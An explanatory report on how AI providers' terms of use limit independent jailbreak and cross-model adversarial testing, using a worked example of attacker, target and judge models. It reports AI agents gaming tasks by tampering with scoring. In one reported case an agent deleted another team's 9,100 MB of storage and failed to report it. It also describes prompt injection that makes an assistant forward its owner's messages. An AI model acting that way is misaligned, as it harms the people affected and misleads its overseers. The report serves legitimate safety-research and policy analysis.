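# How AI Providers' Terms of Use Limit Independent Adversarial Testing Across Models

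## What is cross-model adversarial testing, and which contracts govern it?

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let people use their models over the internet under terms that each provider sets. Researchers often attack a model to learn how it fails, writing inputs meant to make it misbehave and counting how often they succeed. Cross-model adversarial testing does this to models from several providers in one study, or uses one provider's model to attack or grade another's. A team doing this usually has a contract with every provider involved, and the providers compete with one another.

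### The people and the models in a test

Testing by attack is commonly called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with authority to imitate an adversary. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI researchers use it more loosely, for outsiders who probe released systems with or without the company's explicit consent. An AI red teamer often has only the standard terms, without the prior permission that a security red team has.

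Jailbreaking, one kind of red teaming, means getting a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as help with a weapon. Other adversarial tests check whether a model lies or cuts corners during ordinary work, without trying to bypass its safeguards.

An independent tester chooses its own tests and publishes without needing the provider's approval. A contractor who probes a model before release, on the provider's brief and subject to its sign-off, is not independent in this sense. Independent testers still need access to the models. Longpre and colleagues observe that people can use a search engine without an account, whereas the prominent AI models require one, which gives developers more control over who examines their systems.

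Large studies need thousands of attempts, so researchers use models for much of the work. The target model is the one under test, the attacker model writes the attacks, and the judge model grades the results. One model can fill two of these roles, and a person can write the attacks or grade the results instead.

### Why outsiders compare providers

Developers choose which models and tests their own safety reports cover, so readers can rarely compare two reports directly. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to make such comparisons easier. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new releases from many developers and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that the items don't end up in training data.

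One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, such as by tampering with the scoring. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so knowing only who made a model would not have reliably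 predicted its cheating rate.

The cheating benchmark sets agents ordinary tasks. Two others on the tracker use jailbreak attacks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and Gray Swan has results on them for 54 models. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions, in which participants do not know which model they face. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through their safeguards 157,308 times. For a tester on standard terms, jailbreak testing conflicts with the contract much more directly than setting ordinary tasks does, because providers commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards.

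### How a tester becomes bound

Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using ChatGPT, without having to sign anything. A separate document, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, covers residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and forms a contract when they confirm acceptance or start using the service.

Neither contract covers the application programming interface (API), which most large tests use to send prompts and collect replies automatically. OpenAI places its API under a business contract called the Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, the current version took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers services for businesses and developers. Under the May 2025 version, a customer could accept the contract by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the services, and anyone who accepted for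 an organisation also represented that they had the authority to bind it. A doctoral student who opens an API account in a university's name may not have that authority.

Under the May 2025 text, OpenAI also holds the university, as the customer, responsible for everything that happens under its account, and lists students among the possible end users. If a student's test breaches the agreement, OpenAI can ask the university to suspend that student's account, and it may also limit or suspend the university's own access.

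One university can easily hold several of these contracts with the same provider. A researcher who types prompts into a personal ChatGPT account is under the consumer terms, but the Services Agreement applies when the same researcher runs a script through the university's API account. A lecturer using ChatGPT for Teachers has accepted a third contract, OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026). The first step in assessing any test is therefore to identify the account it ran through.

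### The layers, and which one prevails

The customer accepts more than the main agreement. A contract can incorporate another document by reference, which means naming it and making it part of the contract, whether or not the customer has read it. Under the heading "OpenAI Policies", OpenAI incorporates its service-specific terms, its sharing and publication policy, and its usage policies. A usage policy is the provider's list of forbidden uses. Once it is incorporated, violating it is a breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues note that a company can respond by closing the account or going to court.

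Service-specific terms add rules for particular products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, apply to both consumers and businesses. They bar customers from using the image features to help identify a person, a ban that would apply to a researcher testing whether a model reveals strangers' identities. They also require API customers to follow OpenAI's technical documentation, so developer guidance can be contractually binding.

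With so many documents, two of them may disagree. The May 2025 agreement ranks them in section 16.2:

1. the order form, which records what the customer is buying
2. the service-specific terms
3. the main agreement
4. the OpenAI Policies

The usage policies rank last in precedence, so a team that has negotiated permission for red teaming would want it in the order form, which prevails over both those policies and the main agreement. OpenAI treats the written agreement as replacing all earlier or simultaneous communications, so an employee's email granting permission before the contract began would have no effect. OpenAI also declares void any terms that a customer adds to its own purchase order, which a university's purchasing office might otherwise rely on.

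The ranking applies only when the documents conflict. If the order form doesn't mention jailbreaking and the usage policy forbids it, there is no conflict and the ban stands. The ranking is also unclear near the top. OpenAI states in its service terms that they control over the customer's "Agreement", and the Services Agreement includes order forms. The service terms therefore arguably override a special permission in an order form, so a careful drafter would name the service terms in that permission.

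### How the terms change

Under section 16.13 of the May 2025 text, OpenAI can change the agreement or the policies by giving reasonable notice, which can be a posting on its website. If OpenAI judges that a change materially affects the customer, it gives at least 30 days' notice, unless the law requires the change. Other changes apply from the day they are posted. Customers accept changes by continuing to use the service.

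A customer who objects to a change can in practice only stop using the service, because section 11 allows termination only if the other side has failed to cure a material breach, ceased business or become insolvent. Most later changes do not apply to an order form that both sides have signed. Most small research teams buy through an automated ordering page, which does not give them this protection.

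The layers also change at different rates. The Services Agreement was still dated 1 January when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October 2026, but OpenAI revised the service terms three weeks later. A team whose experiments run for most of a year could start and finish under different rules without clicking to accept them, and would need dated copies of each document to show which terms applied on the day of each test.

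### Resellers and negotiated versions

A tester who buys model access through an intermediary still has to account for the provider's terms. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines the order form to include a document the customer signs with a reseller, or the reseller's ordering page. The customer pays the reseller but remains bound by OpenAI's agreement and policies, and the reseller's document ranks first in the order of precedence. Some cloud companies instead offer other firms' models under their own service terms, so the tester has to read both the cloud company's contract and any conditions the model's developer attaches.

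Large buyers can get different terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a government version of the Services Agreement on 30 April 2026. It keeps the same order of precedence and list of restrictions, but OpenAI gave up the right to suspend the whole service merely because the customer has violated a policy. Suspension now requires a legal requirement or a "Security Emergency". This concession is limited, because the standard text defines a security emergency to include any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm or a liability for OpenAI. Using the service does not by itself bind an agency, because the government version takes effect through acceptance of the order form.

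### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot have open models in Gray Swan's cheating comparison. A tester who downloads the weights can run the model on a university computer, where the developer doesn't see the prompts and the tester needs no account that the developer could close.

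The weights still come with a contract of sorts, a licence that permits copying and use, often on conditions. A tester who breaks the conditions may lose the right to use the model and could face a legal claim. However, the developer must first discover the breach and then act through lawyers, whereas a provider with an account system can cut off access itself. A tester who rents the same model from a hosting company again has an account, this time with the host.

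A tester can run openly released weights without any continuing service from the developer. Not all downloadable software allows this. OpenAI, for example, lets business customers install certain software on their own machines, but only for use with its services, and they must delete every copy when the contract ends.

### A worked example: five acts

Suppose a university team wants to know how well a model resists jailbreaks. It uses model A as the attacker, model B as the target and model C as the judge. Each model comes from a different provider, and the team uses each through an ordinary API account in the university's name, with no special permission. The project involves five separate acts.

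1. **Writing the attacks.** The team asks model A for prompts that might get past another model's safeguards. Provider A's usage policy applies to the request, even though the attack is aimed elsewhere.
2. **Attacking the target.** The team sends those prompts to model B. Here the question is whether provider B has an anti-circumvention clause, a term that forbids bypassing a service's safeguards or restrictions.
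3. **Grading the replies.** The team passes the transcripts, some of them harmful, to model C. Provider C's usage policy applies to that material. If C is an OpenAI model, the customer also warrants that it has every permission needed to submit its input, which in this case includes text from A and B.
4. **Training a classifier.** The team uses the graded transcripts to train a small model that sorts replies into harmful and harmless. The transcripts contain output from A, B and C, so three providers' limits on reusing outputs or building competing products may apply. Owning the output does not settle the matter: OpenAI assigns its rights in output to the customer and restricts what the customer may do with it in the same agreement.
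5. **Publishing the data and the classifier.** Other people can now train on the transcripts, and the team cannot control what they build. Publication can also undo an earlier permission, since OpenAI's exception for certain classifiers in the May 2025 text covers only those that the customer does not distribute.

Each act may need its own permission, and one provider cannot give permission for another. Provider B might welcome an attack on its model while provider A objects to its own model writing that attack. If the team replaced B's model with one it had downloaded, it would not need an account to attack that model, but the licence for the model's weights would still apply. The team would also still depend on A to write the attacks and C to grade them.

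## Which terms forbid attacking a provider's own model?

In the second step of the worked example, the university team sends its attack prompts to model B. If B comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok), the team's standard contract almost certainly forbids this. All four companies allow for exceptions, but good faith alone does not qualify a researcher for one.

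### How the four companies word the ban

Under a heading about platform abuse, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in the company's products, including by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", without "prior authorization from Anthropic". Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. According to ConductAtlas, the current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It also covers people who reach Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company or a reseller.

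OpenAI's consumer terms and section 3.3(h) of its May 2025 business agreement forbid customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". ConductAtlas records that OpenAI has revised the business agreement since May 2025, but the federal version approved in April 2026 has the same wording in section 3.3(h), so the current standard agreement probably does too.

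Google's general terms of service, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". The current US version of the terms dates from 30 July (Google, 2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to the products that refer to it, also prohibits circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating the model into breaking Google's policies.

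SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026) also forbids jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Customers may circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an "official Red Team" or have the company's "official written consent".

| Document | Effective date | What customers may not do | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | 12 November 2026 | Intentionally bypass guardrails, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Prior authorization from Anthropic |
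| OpenAI, usage policies | 20 November 2026 | Circumvent safeguards; carry out "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" |
| OpenAI, business agreement, section 3.3(h) | May 2025 text; revised version effective 1 January 2026 | Bypass protective measures or safety mitigations | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, consumer terms | 1 January 2026 | Bypass protective measures or safety mitigations | None in the clause |
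| Google, general terms of service | 30 July 2026 (US) | Jailbreak, prompt adversarially or inject prompts | Google's safety and bug testing programmes |
| Google, generative AI policy | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Circumvent abuse protections or safety filters | Google "may make exceptions", including on scientific grounds |
| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy | 14 August 2026 | Jailbreak, prompt adversarially or inject prompts; circumvent safeguards | Official red team membership or written consent |

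A tester whose target comes from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or DeepSeek has to check that company's own terms for the same points.

Some of these explicit bans are fairly new. OpenAI's *Business terms*, dated 14 November 2023, had no clause on bypassing safeguards, so an API customer who jailbroke a model breached the contract only if the test violated another restriction or a policy the contract incorporated. By May 2025 OpenAI had added such a clause as section 3.3(h). xAI used to ask for its "official blessing" where SpaceXSI now requires written consent. X, the social network that also offers Grok, had no explicit jailbreaking clause in its November 2024 terms but included one from 15 January 2026, as CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports.

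### Does a failed attack break the rule?

Many attack prompts fail, so it matters whether a failed attempt is a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and a prompt that the model refuses does not bypass them. In its consumer terms, OpenAI forbids any "attempt" to reverse engineer the service but leaves that word out of the ban on bypassing safeguards, which supports reading the ban as covering only successful bypasses. Anthropic also tells users that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

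This argument would not help a jailbreak study much, because a team that measures a success rate expects some attempts to succeed, and each success is a bypass. Google and SpaceXSI forbid adversarial prompting itself, so their customers may be in breach as soon as they send the prompt. Google's support page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists attempts to circumvent the company's safety protections among the violations.

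The distinction matters more for a simpler test, in which researchers ask harmful questions outright and count the refusals. Anthropic's clause includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing guardrails. Researchers who ask 500 such questions have bypassed nothing if the model refuses them all, but have arguably breached the contract 30 times if it answers 30. They could reply that any bypass was unintentional, because they only wanted to measure the guardrail and would have been content with a refusal. Even so, their legal position gets weaker as the model answers more of the questions.

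### OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing"

OpenAI does not define this phrase, which was already in its *Usage policies* (2025). Taken literally, it covers any safety test that OpenAI has not invited, including one like Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, which gives an agent ordinary work and bypasses no safeguard.

The safety-testing ban could be read more narrowly, because the same document allows customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", and a cheating test is a kind of evaluation. However, that permission appears in a passage about training other models and is limited to uses "within these boundaries", so it may not affect the ban.

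The ban appears in a list headed "Protect people", shortly after a ban on breaching other people's systems. This placement also suggests that OpenAI may have been thinking of customers who use its models to probe someone else's system without an invitation. On that reading, testing OpenAI's own model would violate the terms only if the test circumvented safeguards.

Both arguments are plausible, but OpenAI can suspend an account before it considers an appeal, so the tester bears the risk of being wrong. An invitation to test removes the doubt only for the testing it covers. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes a programme for reproducible flaws that could cause material harm and have a clear remedy. A comparison of refusal rates across providers would not easily fit those criteria.

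### Getting permission

Anthropic does not explain in its usage policy how to request authorization for jailbreaking. It gives no form or deadline and does not say which employees can grant it. It does give an address for reporting harmful outputs, but testers need authorization before a test and would normally have outputs to report only afterward. SpaceXSI is no clearer about who appoints an official red team or signs a consent.

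Google's general terms refer to its testing programmes, so a researcher can at least look for one to join. Its generative AI policy also comes closest to a research exception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. These exceptions are at Google's discretion, so a researcher with a scientific purpose still needs Google's agreement.

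OpenAI describes its criteria for exceptions in more detail. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. It may require written terms, and the exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The only example it gives is work on national security, intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI does not explain how an outside researcher becomes a partner, and its service terms contain no exception for research or red teaming.

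None of the four companies' usage policies requires the company to explain why it refused permission. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly, but a researcher still waiting for permission has no enforcement decision to appeal.

Researchers have a practical reason to ask permission before testing, because a provider cannot always tell a researcher's jailbreak prompt from a criminal's by the text alone. OpenRouter, an intermediary that offers many companies' models through one account, requires prior approval for red teaming. According to an unofficial copy of its *Red Teaming* page, approval lets OpenRouter coordinate with providers and avoid flagging the tester's account for policy violations. Researchers apply by email, and those who test without approval risk losing access to a provider or to the whole platform. This is a clearer route to permission than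 the four providers' usage policies offer, but a tester would still need to check that the provider itself had agreed.

Prior approval can also compromise independence. The provider learns who is planning a test and could approve a friendly team but refuse a critic who wants to run the same prompts. It could also make approval conditional on seeing the results before publication. A provider could avoid these problems by authorizing a type of testing and letting researchers choose the prompts and control publication. None of the four usage policies commits its company to doing that.

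### The exemption for security research

Anthropic exempts security research on systems that the customer owns or that the owner has authorized the customer to test. It also exempts work within an authorized bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy, which is a set of rules for reporting security flaws to a system's owner. These exemptions do not give customers general permission to jailbreak Claude.

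The exemption begins "This section does not prohibit", so it applies only to the section on compromising computer systems, and the jailbreaking ban is in a different section. A customer may therefore ask Claude to look for vulnerabilities in the customer's own web server, but cannot rely on the exemption to attack Claude's guardrails. Even if the exemption did apply, the customer would need Anthropic's authorization, because Claude is Anthropic's system.

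The terms are harder to apply to products built on Claude. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude and needs to test whether prompt injection could make it promise a refund. The shop operates the chatbot but does not own the model. It could argue that Anthropic's clause protects guardrails "established within our products", whereas the refund rule is the shop's own. If the shop also tried to make the chatbot give instructions for making a poison, it would be attacking Anthropic's guardrails and would need authorization, even though it only wanted to protect its customers.

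Approved users of Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences can get a model with adjusted safeguards. Under the usage policy, membership does not give them permission to jailbreak the remaining safeguards.

### Bans on harmful content

A successful jailbreak can also breach the provider's content rules. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit a range of undesirable outputs, beyond what the law already forbids. The effect on a tester depends on whether the rule bans a purpose or an act. OpenAI forbids using its services for "weapons development", and a researcher checking whether a model refuses questions about weapons is not developing weapons. Google forbids customers to generate content that facilitates illegal activities, so the same researcher could breach that rule as soon as the model answers.

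Anthropic uses both approaches. Its weapons rules mostly cover activities such as designing or producing weapons, but it forbids customers to "request" sex acts in text, and a test prompt is a request whatever its purpose. Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Testers who threaten the model over many turns would have to argue that the threats were necessary for the experiment.

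Testers also risk being reported if they generate sexual material involving children. Anthropic says it will report such material to the relevant authorities, while OpenAI and SpaceXSI report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. None of the three mentions an exception for testers, and a provider's permission could not change the criminal law.

### Accounts, scripts and usage limits

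Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to create several accounts to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar inputs that otherwise violate the policy. Having two accounts is not in itself a breach. But a team that repeats a jailbreak from a new account without authorization, even just to check that the first account's history did not affect the result, would breach both the multiple-account rule and the jailbreaking ban. If Anthropic bans a team member, that person may not continue through a colleague's account, and the colleague may not provide access.

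Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI forbids business customers from sharing one person's login among several users or circumventing usage limits, such as caps on messages or request rates. If an account allows 1,000 requests an hour, a study that needs 50,000 would take 50 hours on one account and ten hours on five. A team that opened four more accounts to save time would be circumventing the limit, even if every prompt were harmless.

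Whether a tester may use a script with OpenAI's models depends on the type of account. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so a researcher who writes a program to send prompts through the ChatGPT website and save the replies breaches them. The business agreement forbids only data extraction that the services do not permit. Because the API is meant for programs to use, a researcher who scripts the same prompts through it under that agreement complies with that restriction.

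SpaceXSI forbids "unauthorized" automated access in one part of its policy and using bots to access the service in another, without the word "unauthorized." The second ban presumably doesn't cover ordinary API use, because the policy also applies to developers, whose programs have to call the models automatically. But that passage has no exception for API use, so a cautious tester would still ask for written confirmation.

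### Reverse engineering and hidden reasoning

Reverse engineering usually means working out how a product is built by examining it. OpenAI's definition includes "model extraction or stealing attacks" and other attempts to discover the service's source code or underlying components. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and uses the replies to reconstruct its internal values or build a copy. An ordinary jailbreak study doesn't do either of these things, because it records what the model will say, not how the model works.

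Some safety tests, such as trying to make a model reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts), come closer to violating OpenAI's ban. OpenAI could call those instructions an underlying component, although the definition does not mention them. The ban applies only as far as the law allows. ConductAtlas describes a similar ban on reverse engineering or replicating components in the terms for Google's Gemini API, and SpaceXSI forbids customers from seeking the source code of its models or algorithms.

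Since 20 November, OpenAI has also forbidden customers to extract "protected reasoning" by gaining unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers may hide some of it. Safety researchers want to read it because it can show whether a model that broke a rule had planned to. They can still study the reasoning OpenAI displays, but making the model reveal the rest may breach this rule, even when that reasoning is harmless.

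### Sending the attacks to model B

If B is Claude, the university team breaches Anthropic's usage policy with the first prompt that gets past a guardrail, because the team intended to get past it and had no special permission. Authorization obtained afterwards would not count, because the policy requires "prior" authorization.

If B is an OpenAI model, a successful jailbreak directly breaches section 3.3(h) of the May 2025 agreement. It also breaches section 3.3(a), which requires customers to follow the usage policies. The team would need permission that covers both "safety mitigations" and unsolicited safety testing, because permission that mentioned only the first could leave the ban on the second in place. OpenAI classes inputs and outputs that violate section 3.3 as "Abusive Customer Content", which it may keep after the contract ends if the law requires it or if keeping it is reasonably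 necessary to protect its services or others from harm.

The team might also dispute which version of OpenAI's usage policies applies, but the October 2025 policies and the later version both forbid unsolicited safety testing. The May 2025 agreement refers to the version in force at the latest of three dates: when the agreement took effect, when the customer made its most recent order, and when it last renewed. A university that renewed in September 2026 could therefore argue that the October 2025 policies still govern its account, although another part of the agreement lets updates take effect after notice.

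If B is Google's Gemini, the general terms rule out adversarial prompting unless the team is taking part in one of Google's programmes. The team's one lawful way to see more of the model's behaviour is to use less restrictive safety settings. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow applications with such settings, though these may be subject to Google's review and approval. A researcher who turns down a filter with a control that Google supplies has not circumvented it. However, results obtained with weaker filters would not show how well the normal configuration resists attack.

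If B is Grok, the team is probably in breach once it sends the first prompt, whether or not the attack works.

If the team wanted to attack all four companies' models, a refusal from one company would leave a gap in the comparison. Each company also put a new version of at least one relevant document into effect between 30 July and 20 November 2026, so a team testing throughout that period would have had to check its position with all four again.

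## Which terms limit using one model to test or train another?

In the worked example, the university team attacks model B only in the second of five acts. A provider's ban on jailbreaking its own model hardly applies to the other four, which range from writing the attacks to publishing the results. For those, the team has to check two other clauses. The competitive-use clause forbids using a service or its outputs to build something that competes with the provider. The output-reuse clause limits what customers may do with a model's outputs, especially training other models on them. Anthropic also restricts the use of Claude against other companies' systems.

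### What counts as competing with a provider

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", according to ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*. Training competing models is only one example, so software with no model in it could also breach the clause. Customers also may not attempt any of this or support anyone else's attempt. The terms were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas captured them on 21 October 2026.

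As ConductAtlas points out, Anthropic does not define "competing". Anthropic makes an exception for what it has "expressly approved", but those words come directly after a ban on reselling the service and may apply only to resale. A team with written approval would be safe on either reading, because a company can waive its own clause.

OpenAI's ban is narrower. Section 3.3(e) of its May 2025 business agreement applies only if the customer uses outputs to develop an AI model that competes with OpenAI's products and services. As with section 3.3(h), the current version probably keeps the same wording. OpenAI's consumer terms include a similar ban.

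Google forbids Gemini API customers from using the service "to develop models that compete" with it. This clause covers any use of the service, while OpenAI's covers only the use of outputs. The difference is small in practice. For example, a developer who has a model write the training code for a competing model has used both the service and its output.

xAI's wording was the broadest. Before the company became SpaceXSI, its enterprise terms forbade customers from using a service to "help develop" any product or service "similar to or competitive with" its own. This covered products that were similar to Grok but didn't compete with it. SpaceXSI may have changed the wording since, so testers should check the current contract.

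A published safety benchmark rarely counts as competing under any of these clauses. It consists of test questions and a scoring method, so it isn't a model, and it does a different job from Claude or Grok. The case is less clear if the benchmark includes its own judge model, since people could use that judge instead of paying a provider to grade replies.

A commercial red-teaming tool is harder to classify. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to write software that attacks its clients' chatbots, and sells subscriptions to the software. Whether Anthropic's clause allows this depends on whether Anthropic sells a product that does the same job. If Anthropic launched its own testing product, the start-up could be in breach without any change in the terms. OpenAI's and Google's clauses would not apply to the tool unless the start-up also developed a model for it, such as one that writes attacks.

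Whether a rival developer's internal evaluation breaks a ban on using Claude to build competing models depends on what the developer does with the results. Comparing two finished models for a launch announcement does not build a model. If the developer runs the comparison every week and adjusts its training wherever Claude scores higher, it is arguably using Claude to build a competing model, even though none of Claude's answers enter the training data. Safety evaluation inside AI companies often works this way, because developers usually measure a weakness in order to fix it. OpenAI's limited permission for evaluation and benchmarking does not settle how far a rival may act on the scores. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, which showed that a provider may enforce such a ban against a competitor.

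### Training other models on the outputs

Under Anthropic's usage policy, customers may not "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorization, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. The ban covers a small classifier as well as a rival chatbot. A team has to satisfy both this policy and the commercial terms.

Anthropic gives "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples of what the clause bans. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's abilities. The main words of the clause cover any AI model. The team could still argue that the examples limit the ban to copying Claude, and that a classifier which only labels text harmful or harmless copies very little. That argument is even weaker if Claude graded the transcripts, because the classifier would then be learning to reproduce Claude's judgements.

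Much research involves no training. For example, a team can count successful attacks, compare Claude's grades with a person's, or paste Claude's replies into another model's prompt without changing any model's weights.

Google's general terms and its API terms set different rules. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct* records that the general terms forbid customers to use Google's AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology". Like Anthropic's policy, this ban covers even models that don't compete with the provider's own. However, Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* notes that most of its developer API products have their own terms. A researcher therefore probably may not train a classifier on replies copied from the Gemini app. If the same replies are collected through the API, the researcher only has to avoid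 training competing models.

The rules on jailbreaking also depend on the type of account. Google's general terms make an exception for its own testing programmes, but the Gemini API terms forbid any attempt to bypass the safety features and do not repeat that exception. An API customer who wants to jailbreak Gemini should get permission that refers to the API terms.

Google is stricter about replies that draw on its search engine through a feature called Grounding with Google Search. Customers may not "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" these replies, and may store them only for a few listed purposes. Using the feature to study whether Gemini repeats false claims from websites would almost necessarily breach this rule, because the study would have to analyze the replies. A jailbreak study can avoid the problem by leaving the feature off.

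### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement includes a "Permitted Exception" to its ban on competing models. Customers may use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties. They may also use outputs to fine-tune (further train) the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. OpenAI's 2023 business terms had almost the same exception.

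A team needs this exception only if its classifier competes with something OpenAI offers. Otherwise, publishing the classifier does not breach section 3.3(e).

A classifier for harmful replies is a borderline case because OpenAI offers developers a similar moderation model. The team could argue that a research classifier with no customers takes no business from OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the exception would be pointless if classifiers never competed, and that developers might well replace its moderation model with one they can download for free.

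If the classifier does compete, the team is protected only while it keeps the classifier private, which makes the research harder to reproduce. Suppose a paper reports that the classifier labeled 8% of a model's replies harmful. Other researchers would normally check this by running the same classifier on the same transcripts. Without it, they could train their own from the published method, but it would differ slightly from the original. If they then got 11%, they would not know how much of the difference came from using a different classifier.

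Even sending the classifier to a co-author at another university may count as distribution, because that university is a third party. The team might be able to host the classifier and let outsiders submit text to it, since they would neither receive a copy nor pay for access. That reading of the terms is plausible but untested. Hosting would let others check individual results, but only while the team kept the service running.

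The exception also covers only certain kinds of model. A judge that gives each reply a score and a sentence of explanation is probably still "primarily intended" to classify. An attacker model does not qualify, however carefully the team guards it, because it writes new text.

Some developers allow this kind of training. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with few conditions, and expressly permitted distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, also allows people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Three months earlier, Meta's Llama 3 licence had forbidden using outputs to improve other large language models. A team that uses permissively licensed models to produce and grade its training data can publish the resulting classifier,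 although the grades may be less accurate than a leading commercial model's.

### Using Claude to attack another company's model

Before a team uses Claude to write attacks on another company's model, it has to consider Anthropic's ban on using Claude for actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services".

Read literally, this clause covers the team, because another provider's model is a service with guardrails. Anthropic uses the word "guardrails" for Claude's safeguards when it bans jailbreaking. The clause appears in the fraud section, which has no exception for research. Anthropic did write exceptions for authorized security research into its rules on surveillance and on compromising computer systems, so it could have added one here.

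The clause's context suggests a narrower reading. It comes between bans on manipulative products and on plagiarism, in a list headed "Do Not Engage in Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices" that also covers counterfeit goods, phishing and pyramid schemes. Courts often interpret an unclear item in a list by looking at the items around it. Read that way, the clause is aimed at someone who uses Claude to get fake listings past a marketplace's filters, not at a researcher measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

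This argument may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* state that section titles "will not be interpreted". If that rule applies here, the team could not rely on the word "Fraudulent" in the heading, though it could still point to the other items in the list. The school terms also treat neither side as the drafter, which would stop the team from arguing that an unclear clause should count against the company that wrote it. Their competitive-use clause is identical to the one in the commercial terms, so the commercial terms may well share these rules of interpretation.

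Anthropic does not explain in the policy which reading it intends. A team planning a long study that uses Claude as the attacker should ask Anthropic before starting.

The target matters too. If provider B has agreed to the test, the team is not circumventing B's terms, and it can argue that the attack does not circumvent B's guardrails either. If the target is an open model running on the university's own computer, it is hard to call it someone else's platform or service.

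Anthropic separately forbids customers to use Claude to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" in systems or applications without the owner's authorization. A jailbreak is not obviously a vulnerability, since a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, for example, exposes no private data and gives the attacker no control over the provider's computers. An email with hidden instructions that make an AI assistant forward its owner's messages fits the ordinary meaning of exploiting a vulnerability well. A team that used Claude to build a tool for sending such emails to assistants from six companies would also risk breaching Anthropic's ban on automated tools for compromising multiple systems at scale.

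Anthropic's exemption for security research does apply to this part of the policy, so the team can use Claude to look for weaknesses in an assistant that is built on a downloaded model and runs on the team's own server. If the assistant calls another provider's model over the internet, the university operates only part of the system and would be safer with that provider's permission.

Replacing Claude with an OpenAI model does not clearly solve the problem, because OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" may cover this use. Google's additional terms for the Gemini API protect only Google's own safety features, but customers must also follow Google's prohibited-use policy.

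### The remaining four acts of the worked example

A team has the clearest case for using model A to write attacks on model B (act one) if B's provider has agreed to the test or the team runs B itself. Even then, the team must accept a refusal from model A. If model A is Claude, for example, and the team tricks it into writing an attack it declined to write, the team has jailbroken Claude and needs Anthropic's authorization for that too.

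**Asking model C to grade the replies (act three)** conflicts with the fewest clauses because it does not build or train anything. The main risk comes from what provider C may do with the transcripts. On the free tier of the Gemini API, Google may use submitted material to develop its own machine learning technologies, and human reviewers may read it. If the transcripts include Claude's replies, the team has given Google, a competitor of Anthropic, material to train on. Anthropic could say that this supports a third party's attempt to train a competing model.

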